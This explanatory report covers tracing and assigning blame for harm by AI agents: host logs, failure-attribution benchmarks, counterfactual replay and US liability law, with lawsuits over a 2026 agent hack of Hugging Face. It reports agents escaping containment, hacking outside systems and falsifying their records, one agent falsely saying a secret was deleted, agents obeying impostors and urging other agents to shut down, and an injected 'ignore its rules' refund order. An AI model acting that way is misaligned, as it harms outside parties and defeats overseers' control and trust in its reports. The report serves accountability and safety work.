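Trusting IDs too much could also lead to false accusations. An attacker could copy an innocent user's ID, and that user might lack the money or expertise to show what was wrong with the system. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Chocron and colleagues similarly want the host's abuse team or a legal process to review each match before anyone acts on it.

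Some engineers think that websites shouldn't learn which agent is visiting, because they worry that sites could use signatures to discriminate between agents. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that a trusted organisation vet each agent's operator and issue an anonymous credential. The website can then check that the organisation has approved the visitor without learning who the visitor is, and can still limit the number of requests each agent makes.

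Their proposal gives up a good deal of accountability. A website can't use the credential to block one particular agent, connect its visits or audit its behaviour, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that some patterns of misuse become harder to detect. But an anonymous credential wouldn't prevent a search for planted markers, because that search relies on the host's log. An agent could therefore be anonymous to the websites it visits but still be traced through its host after a serious complaint. This seems a better compromise than showing every website an ID, provided the host can resist improper requests.

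Planted markers are less of a burden than IDs. The host searches only the sessions active at the time, and many hosts already run similar classifiers to catch dangerous requests. Compulsory IDs could shut out people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for issuing IDs, like the one that made secure website certificates common. They also recommend testing IDs in limited experiments, mainly with agents that move large sums or contact people, while still letting agents without IDs use services.

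### Suspending the account

Once a host has found the account, it can preserve the logs as evidence and suspend the account without restricting or retiring the model. It doesn't need to know whether the model, the instructions or a hidden command on a web page caused the harm. The host needs to stop a hijacked agent that is leaking private data no matter who is to blame, and it can restore the account once the deployer has fixed the problem.

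The host doesn't need to identify the model separately, since the session log will normally show which one was used. An invented complaint number and one search could therefore help the gym member more than any comparison of writing styles.

Suspending an account can still affect people who weren't responsible if many agents share it. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, the codes that software uses to log in to a service. Only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If the gym's software firm served all two hundred of its customers through one account, suspending it would also cut off the other 199, which might have done nothing wrong. The host would do better to block the one session and require the firm to deal with the customer. This would be much easier if each agent had its own key or ID.

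A determined deployer can also open a new account or move to another host. The authority would then have to trace the agent again, and hosts would need a way to recognise a returning customer. Identity checks help most with this. But if agents on many unrelated accounts start harming people in the same way, closing the accounts one at a time is unlikely to solve the problem, and the host has good reason to examine what those agents have in common, including the model.

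## Was the model the cause, or another part of the system?

Even when a host's log shows which model an agent was running on, the model may not have caused the failure. In one experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher took the name of an agent's owner on Discord, a chat service, and gave the agent orders that only the owner should be able to give. In a channel where the two had already been talking, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused. In a new private channel, with no record of that conversation, the same agent accepted the false name. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

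The model was the same both times. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help at least on Discord. Withdrawing the model would have been a drastic way to solve the same problem.

### Six causes and their remedies

An agent can do harm because of its model's training, but also because of almost anything around the model. Each cause has a different remedy:

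| Cause | How it might look in the gym's case | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model makes threats far more often than similar models, whoever deploys it | Retraining, restriction or withdrawal |
| The deployer's instructions | The gym tells the agent to prevent cancellations and sets no boundaries | Better instructions |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can send any number of messages without approval | A limit, or approval by a person |
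| A poisoned document | A web page the agent reads contains hidden orders to harass members | Removing the page and screening outside content |
| A faulty tool | The membership database still lists the woman as a member after she cancels | Repairing the database |
| Another agent | A sales agent keeps passing her name back to the customer-service agent | Changing how the two agents exchange work |

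A failure is a direct reason to restrict or withdraw a model only if the model's training caused it. Failures often have other causes. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems, which found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

The model and another part of the system often both contribute to a failure. If a model follows hidden instructions on a web page much more readily than its competitors do, both the page and the model's training are causes. Retraining the model would protect everyone who deploys it, while removing the page protects only one deployer.

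### Several contributors at once

Some of the failures that Shapira and colleagues provoked had several contributing causes. In one, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. When somebody reminded the agent to check for a holiday, it tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people the document listed as banned and shared the link with another agent unprompted.

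The researcher wrote the harmful rules, and the model's output followed them. The agent also had permission to remove people, and its software let it store a stranger's document as a source of instructions. Changing any one of these might have prevented at least some of the damage.

On another occasion, the same agent promised to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own email set-up, with that person's approval. The agent had no email until its owner reinstalled the software, and the secret was still on the email provider's server. Giving the agent a tool for deleting emails would have been a better remedy than replacing the model.

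Two agents can also cause a problem that neither would cause alone. A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens.

In another case, the company hosting the model may have been responsible. An agent's answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher, broke off with an "unknown error". The agent used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model hosted by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to Moonshot's service. If they are right, the model might work normally on another company's servers.

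These researchers were trying to make agents fail, so their cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

Harm can occur even when every component does roughly what its designers intended. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company chatbot for mental health support. An employee tells it they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's classifier labels the case a crisis. A language model then writes a response to match, and the employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report.

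Neumann and Singh call this build-up of effects a cascade. They want auditors to test components together as well as separately, and to find out which company controls each one. Testing the language model alone would reveal little here, since its response fitted the information it received. Open weights wouldn't solve this either, because auditors might still be unable to see the other companies' software around the model. The simplest remedy might be for a person to check each case before the system files a report.

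### Finding the responsible step in a log

In the usual test of failure attribution, the investigator starts with a log from a group of agents, such as a planner, a web searcher and a programmer, that failed at a task. The investigator has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is usually the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed.

The best-known test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and step. Its logs average 9 steps for automatically assembled systems and 29 for hand-built ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best method originally found the right step only about 14% of the time.

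Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave logs to several current models and asked for the responsible step. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead trained a small network on the internal activity of an open-weight model as it processed each log. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

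| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| ReCast | not reported | 45.4 | not reported | 33.3 |

The percentages for the first three models are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long logs would be a single log.

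Scores can be much higher when the failures are artificial. ReCast found the right step 91.4% of the time on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failures. The benchmark's designers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step, then inserted an error, so they knew which step caused the failure. But ReCast had trained on other logs from this benchmark and not on any from Who&When, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

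Incomplete logs are part of the difficulty. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log in at least 21% of Who&When cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records. Their method found the right step 17% of the time with only the agents' output, 30% with the full record, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the system.

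Experts also disagree about which step failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked 289 logs differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, for example, while another finds either order acceptable. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

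The choice of definition can change which agent gets the blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Correcting the invented fact would have prevented the failure, so under the usual definition the first agent is responsible. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. If different companies supplied the agents, the choice of definition would determine which company looks responsible.

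Failure attribution is useful for deciding where to look first, but it picks the wrong step in roughly half of cases or more, which makes it too unreliable for assigning blame. The failures in these tests are also usually unfinished or wrongly completed tasks, not harm to a person. And several agents in one system often run on the same model, so correctly naming the planner as the agent that failed doesn't show that its model was at fault.

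Sometimes the task is faulty, as when OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises that nobody could solve. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a tool that runs code and tests to distinguish agents' faults from defective tasks. It agreed with human judges almost as well as they agreed with one another, but weaker models too often classified the task as defective.

### Running the event again

A log can show that a step came before the harm, but not what would have happened without that step. Counterfactual replay tries to find out. Investigators restore the agent to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it continue. Shah's tool, also called Causal Agent Replay, offers five changes:

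- draw the same model's next decision again;
- force a different action;
- replace the result of a tool call;
- edit the record that the model receives;
- use a different model from that point on.

A model's output varies from run to run, so investigators have to repeat each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call is the obviously harmful step, but by then the decision is already in the record. If investigators restart the agent just before the call, it will nearly always issue the refund again, but it may refuse if they restart it just before the decision.

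Restarting at the order lookup may also prevent the refund, but only because the agent then repeats the later decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still makes a statistically clear difference. This rule identified the right step in an artificial example with a known answer. The demonstrations used simulated tools because replaying with real ones could issue real refunds.

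### What a replay of 400 runs can show

Suppose the gym's software firm has a full record of the session in which the agent told the member that her trainer would lose his job. Testers restore the agent to the moment before it wrote that message and run it 200 times with the suspect model. It makes the threat in 18 runs, or 9%. They repeat this with a substitute from the firm's other supplier, and the agent makes the threat in 6 of 200 runs, or 3%. The excess fraction is the share of the suspect model's harmful runs above the number expected with the substitute:

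(0.09 − 0.03) / 0.09 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

The suspect model produced 12 more threats than the substitute, which is good evidence that the choice of model affects how often such threats occur in this situation. It is weaker evidence that the model caused the one message the member received, because nobody can tell whether the substitute would have written it too.

If the two rates are exact, the excess fraction is the minimum share of the suspect model's threats that switching models would have prevented. If we paired each of the suspect model's runs with a run of the substitute under the same random conditions, the substitute's 6 threats might all occur in runs where the suspect model also made one. Switching would then have prevented 12 of the 18 threats. If the 6 threats all occurred in other runs, switching would have prevented all 18. The probability that the substitute would have avoided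 a randomly chosen threat by the suspect model is therefore between 67% and 100%.

The rates are estimates, however. With 200 runs of each model, the 95% confidence interval for the excess fraction is about 18% to 86%. With 2,000 runs of each model and the same rates, it would narrow to about 56% to 75%.

The result also depends on the substitute. The excess fraction would be zero if the substitute had made the threat in 9% of runs and 100% if it had never made the threat, though the suspect model would be equally dangerous in every case. Investigators should therefore choose a substitute that the deployer could realistically have used, and do so before they see any results.

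A high excess fraction doesn't rule out other causes either. Suppose the testers add a rule that blocks all messages to people who have cancelled, and the threats stop with both models. The lack of that rule then has an excess fraction of 100%, while the suspect model has one of 67%. Some threats required both the suspect model and the lack of the rule, so they count towards both figures. The figures therefore add up to more than 100% and can't be shares of the blame.

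Shah's tool divides responsibility between steps using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. The same formula works for the model and the missing rule. It averages each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added, starting here from the substitute model with the rule in place:

| Cause | Increase if added first | Increase if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
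| Suspect model | 0 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Missing rule | 3 points | 9 points | 6 points |

The model accounts for one-third of the nine points and the missing rule for two-thirds. But the choice of remedy depends more on what works than on these shares. Adding the rule protects members with either model, so this gym doesn't need to stop using the suspect one. If the model also made threats three times as often for many other deployers, its developer would have good reason to retrain or restrict it.

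### When the replay differs from the original

These tests assume that the replay recreates the original conditions. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to identical input even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the calculations depend on how many requests the server handles together. A local model with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly. The host may also have updated or retired the model since the event, in which case the testers would be studying a different model. Outside conditions also change, as web pages disappear and customers stop replying.

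Even a saved copy of the environment may be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) replaced the model with a fixed script, saved a test environment at 24 points, restored it from each point and compared what followed with the original run. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did.

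The saved files were identical, but they left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Copies restored from the same save agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved this position, every restored run matched the original. The earlier mismatches never changed the final result in this experiment, but nobody measured whether they would have changed a real model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames something in an agent's history to report how closely the replay matched the original.

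Another drawback of switching models partway through is that the substitute inherits everything the suspect model wrote and may treat it as its own thinking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a wrong claim when it appeared to come from someone else than when it appeared to be their own earlier thought. If the suspect model went wrong early, testers should also run the substitute from the beginning.

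### Turning causes into responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose using such evidence to calculate each party's responsibility. Provenance here means a record of how each component and decision contributed to the result. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm without that party's decisions).

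A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap. A larger table, which the paper calls a responsibility tensor, divides each party's responsibility into areas such as law, standards and professional duty.

In the gym's case, κ is 0.06 for the model's developer and 0.09 for the firm that left out the rule. If both could have foreseen the threats and no responsibility is assigned to institutions, the developer gets 40% of the responsibility and the firm gets 60%. The Shapley value, calculated from the same runs, gave the developer 33% and the firm 67%. Neither split is more factual, so people have to choose a formula as well as decide what each party should have foreseen. Hu and colleagues accept that people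 will dispute the weights, and they want the weights set openly for each field.

An example from Hu and colleagues shows how much more evidence is needed to assign responsibility for a failure than to predict one. A monitor tracked agents using websites and learned which patterns of behaviour tended to come before a failed task. It gave badly chosen search queries a risk of 0.51 and switching to an outside search engine a risk of 0.43. Hu and colleagues assign the queries to the developer of the agent's search skill and the switching to the platform operator. But the monitor found only a correlation, so to show that either company caused the failures, someone would have to change its component and run the task again.

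Part of their legal argument is also out of date. They say that the presumption of fault in the EU AI Liability Directive cannot apply when harm comes from the interaction of components, but the directive was only a proposal, and the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The case for better records doesn't depend on the directive. Whether a replay would satisfy a court's test of causation is a separate legal question.

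### Which records to keep, and where

Chen and colleagues' benchmark is a good starting point for what to record. For each step, it contains the agent's name, its complete input, its output, and each tool call with its arguments, result and status. For each run, it adds the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. An investigation into harm would also need permissions, approvals and enough detail to repeat the run:

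| Record | What it helps to establish | Who is best placed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts, including outside documents | Whether the deployer or a stranger gave the instruction | Deployer, with the host's log as a check |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model to test, and how | Host |
| Tool calls and results | Whether a tool failed or the model misused it | Deployer and the tool's supplier |
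| Permissions at the time | Whether the agent had more access than it needed | Deployer |
| Approvals, with what the person saw | Whether somebody knowingly allowed the action | Deployer |
| Saved environment, including random-number positions | Whether a replay matches the original run | Deployer |

The program and the tools should produce these records, because an agent's own account can be wrong. The agent that wiped its email setup reported that the secret was gone when it wasn't, and agents in the July 2026 attack falsified some of their records. The agent also shouldn't have permission to change the log.

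Linking the log entries with hashes can help detect tampering. A hash is a short code calculated from every character of a piece of data. If each entry includes the hash of the one before, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. Calculating a hash doesn't require a private key, so somebody who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the deployer should regularly send the latest hash to an outside organisation, which can later check the log against it. The hash alone tells that organisation nothing about the gym's customers.

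Hashes can't reveal an event the deployer never recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. To find those, an investigator has to compare the deployer's log with the records of the host and the tools' suppliers. If the host's log shows 900 model calls in a month and the deployer's shows 600, the investigator should start with the 300 calls missing from the deployer's log.

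## Who is legally responsible under the law as it stands?

Complete logs can show that a missing rule or a model's training led to the harm. To win a case, the person harmed must also show that somebody broke a legal duty or is liable even without fault. Only a person or an organisation can be liable, so a court can often decide a case about an AI agent without learning which model it ran on.

A claimant may have several routes. The table gives a simplified version of US law, where most of the current cases are:

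| Route | What the claimant must prove | Must the model be known? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused harm as a result | Only if the carelessness concerned a particular model |
| Product liability | A business supplied a defective product, or gave too little warning, and this caused harm | The product must be known, but it may be a whole app |
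| Responsibility for an agent's acts | The agent was acting for the defendant | No |
| Contract | The defendant broke a binding promise | No |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares | No |
| Consumer protection | The defendant's business practice was unlawful, unfair or misleading | No |
| Hacking laws | The defendant knowingly or intentionally got into a computer without permission | No, but what the staff knew is crucial |

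### Negligence

The usual test of causation in negligence is whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had been careful. Replaying the incident with a substitute model doesn't apply this test, because it compares two models rather than careless and careful conduct.

In the gym's case, the test favours a claim against the software firm. The firm sold a settings file with no rule for stopping, and in the imagined replay the threats ended with either model once testers added one. The member could prove this without knowing which model wrote the message. To sue the model's developer, she would have to identify the model and show that the developer had trained, tested or sold it carelessly. The model made threats three times as often as a competitor's, which would help her case, but a model can be worse without its developer having been careless.

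The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle. American courts are wary of negligence claims for distress without physical injury or for purely financial loss, and these make up much of the harm that agents do online.

A Georgia court's ruling in May 2025 shows how hard it can be to prove carelessness. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had shown only that ChatGPT could make mistakes. The judge reasoned that if this were enough to prove fault, OpenAI would be at fault simply for operating ChatGPT.

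Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The accident must be of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness, and the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it. In the July attack, OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems, so it had the necessary control. It is less clear that such attacks rarely happen without carelessness, since nobody knows how often a careful company would lose control of its agents. The inference is even weaker for an agent like the gym's, which combines parts from several companies.

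### Is a model a product?

Under strict product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. The two main tests for a defective design are whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The second test often depends on whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. A separate claim, failure to warn, covers dangers the maker should have told users about.

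All this applies only to products, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Judges in New Jersey used a program to estimate the risk of releasing people before trial. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the program was not a product under the state's law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially and partly because it provided information and guidance.

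Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long use of the chatbot app Character.AI, and she sued the company behind it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let Garcia's product liability claims continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas that the chatbot expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the underlying model. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

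Judge Conway's distinction may help people harmed by agents. An agent that deletes a customer's files has done more than express an idea, and the lack of an approval step looks like an ordinary design defect. The threatening messages from the gym's agent are harder to classify, because the harm comes from the words.

Strict product liability generally covers only products that a business sells or otherwise distributes. OpenAI had never released the prototype behind most of the July attack, so product liability is a poor fit. None of the three California lawsuits described below is based on it.

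The law makes a rare exception for claimants who can't identify the maker. In 1980 California's Supreme Court considered claims from women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies made to the same formula. It let the women sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, with each company paying in proportion to its share. Courts have seldom extended this rule to other products. They are unlikely to extend it to language models, because the models differ from one another and a developer could fairly object to paying for harm caused by a competitor's more dangerous model.

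### Answering for an agent's acts

An employer is normally liable when an employee harms someone in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. AI agents do not fit this rule easily, because in law an "agent" is a person or organisation that acts for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Somebody who uses an instrument is liable for using it carelessly, but not automatically for everything it does.

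A company that supplies software can be a legal agent. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screened applications for employers, on the theory that the company, not the software, was the employers' agent.

The best-known decision about a deployer's responsibility is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada didn't accept applications after the trip, as another page of its website explained.

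Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal decided the case without any information from the airline about what kind of chatbot it was.

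The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot answering the kind of question it was deployed to answer. A deployer would have a better defence if its agent did something unrelated to its task, or followed a stranger's orders as agents did in Shapira and colleagues' experiments.

Contract law is simpler. Most US states have adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract for the parties they serve even if no human reviewed the terms. If the gym's agent agrees to cancel a membership without a fee, the gym may well have to honour the agreement. But contracts usually bind only the parties who made them. The member probably has no contract with the model's developer, and the gym's contract with its software firm may limit what the gym can recover from the firm.

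### Nuisance and consumer protection

The remaining routes suit public authorities and campaigners because they concern a company's conduct towards many people. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. A court can order the defendant to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement.

In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against three companies for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The authorities did not have to prove whose paint was on which wall. By the same reasoning, a state could sue a developer for dangerous testing without proving which model attacked which server. Courts in other states have been stricter. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids.

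Consumer protection laws cover unfair and misleading business practices. Florida's law, for instance, counts a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A state can prove deception by comparing what a company said about its safety with what it did, whichever model was involved.

All three California suits use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which also covers any business practice that breaks another law. Some plaintiffs can therefore use it to rely on a statute that they could not use directly.

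### The three California suits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that the July attack broke the state's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and of introducing a "computer contaminant".

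Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit. Only the owner or lessee of a computer or data can sue directly under the hacking law, so LASST is suing under the Unfair Competition Law. That law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In a 2023 case about a doctors' association, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of diversion as a possible basis for suing.

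Knowledge is the hardest thing for LASST to prove. It argues that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber safeguards and to give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The alerts that staff received in June and early July support the argument, but staff could have known that agents were probing an internal network without knowing that they would break into another company. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

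LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not create a new kind of liability. The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else shares the blame.

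On 12 November four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. LASST's lawyers are among those representing the groups. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists further incidents, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. The groups argue that the companies neither understand nor reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan for preventing harm.

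The incidents described at the start of that complaint involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The opening's case against Google, Meta and SpaceX relies on warnings about AI from those companies' own researchers and executives. These warnings are useful evidence that the companies could foresee harm, but the groups will still have to show what each company did that was unlawful or unfair.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than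 80 times during testing.

In the opening of its complaint, the state attributes the attack to "experimental versions" of OpenAI's models without naming them. One of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. That would matter to someone deciding whether to withdraw Sol, but it hardly affects the state's case, because OpenAI developed and ran both models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta. But Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas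 with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for sending them to sea without working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though few tugboat companies supplied radios. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If every lab knew that its agents might escape, that could even help California show that OpenAI should have expected an escape.

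### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The state blames conversations with ChatGPT for suicides, for helping mass shooters and for addiction among children. At least eight states had similar suits against OpenAI by November, according to Boone.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, four of them under the state's consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

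Florida pleads both tests for the design claim. It argues that ordinary users don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, and that OpenAI could have built a useful chatbot without the features that caused harm. The state defines the product as ChatGPT, which has run on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, so it doesn't have to prove a separate defect in each model. But it does single out GPT-4o, alleging that Altman pushed to release it without enough safety review.

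This approach works well for claims about marketing and missing safeguards, which can apply to ChatGPT as a whole. It is less convincing for a claim about an individual death. If OpenAI shows that the person used a version with better protections, the state would need to know which model and settings they were using that day.

OpenAI responded that it continuously updates ChatGPT's training to recognise acute distress, calm dangerous conversations and direct people to real-world help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). The state could use these updates to argue that a safer design was possible, while OpenAI could use them as evidence that it took care.

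### What the plaintiffs want the courts to order

The suits mainly ask for changes in what the companies do:

| Plaintiff | Main legal basis | Relief sought |
|---|---|---|
| LASST | Unfair competition, through the hacking law | An injunction against unauthorised access and unfair practices; no damages |
| Four groups | Unfair competition | An injunction |
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and surrender of profits |
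| Florida | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | An injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation |

LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. The ban would cover OpenAI's agents. The word "knowingly" weakens it, because OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were behind the attack. A judge may also hesitate to issue an order that largely repeats existing law. Still, such an order would make it harder for OpenAI to excuse ignoring an alert, and disobeying it could bring penalties for contempt of court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

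Florida's complaint asks the court to ban the practices it describes, including offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. It doesn't expressly ask for any model to be withdrawn, but if a judge granted the ban in full, OpenAI might have to withdraw a model in Florida until it had tested it properly. Lotz reports that on 28 September Uthmeier went further and asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. That would be much broader than withdrawing one model, and the state wouldn't need to identify which model had caused any particular harm.

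The abatement California wants could also affect a model. If a judge found that OpenAI couldn't test a model safely, ending the nuisance might mean ending those tests. But the state's allegations are mostly about containment, monitoring and honesty, and OpenAI could correct problems in all three while keeping the model.

A private suit shows how a court might restrict some of a model's functions. The plaintiff, suing as Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions. Doe wants OpenAI to stop providing therapy through ChatGPT and to block it from producing certain diagnostic-style psychological analyses, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The same model could remain available for other uses.

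A developer might worry that retiring a model would look like an admission of guilt. California's rules of evidence partly address this by barring plaintiffs from using precautions a company took after an event to prove that it was negligent. Plaintiffs therefore couldn't cite OpenAI's decision to lock away its prototype as proof of negligence. The state's courts have not applied this protection to strict product liability claims, though, so retiring a commercial model could carry more legal risk.

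### When nobody told the agent to do harm

The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

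Members of the Trump administration have more confidence in the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. He and David Sacks, who used to lead the White House's AI policy, argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but such a warning doesn't give victims a legal claim.

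Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, which would be a likely defendant in such cases, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. In its public replies to the California suits, OpenAI stresses the steps it has taken since July but does not explain who should pay when an agent acts against its instructions.

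Both sides are partly right, because the answer depends on the kind of claim. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a company that runs hacking agents without proper containment can be liable for the damage even if it wanted them to stay inside the test, just as a dog's owner can be liable for leaving the gate open. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so a negligence claim in this case doesn't require new law.

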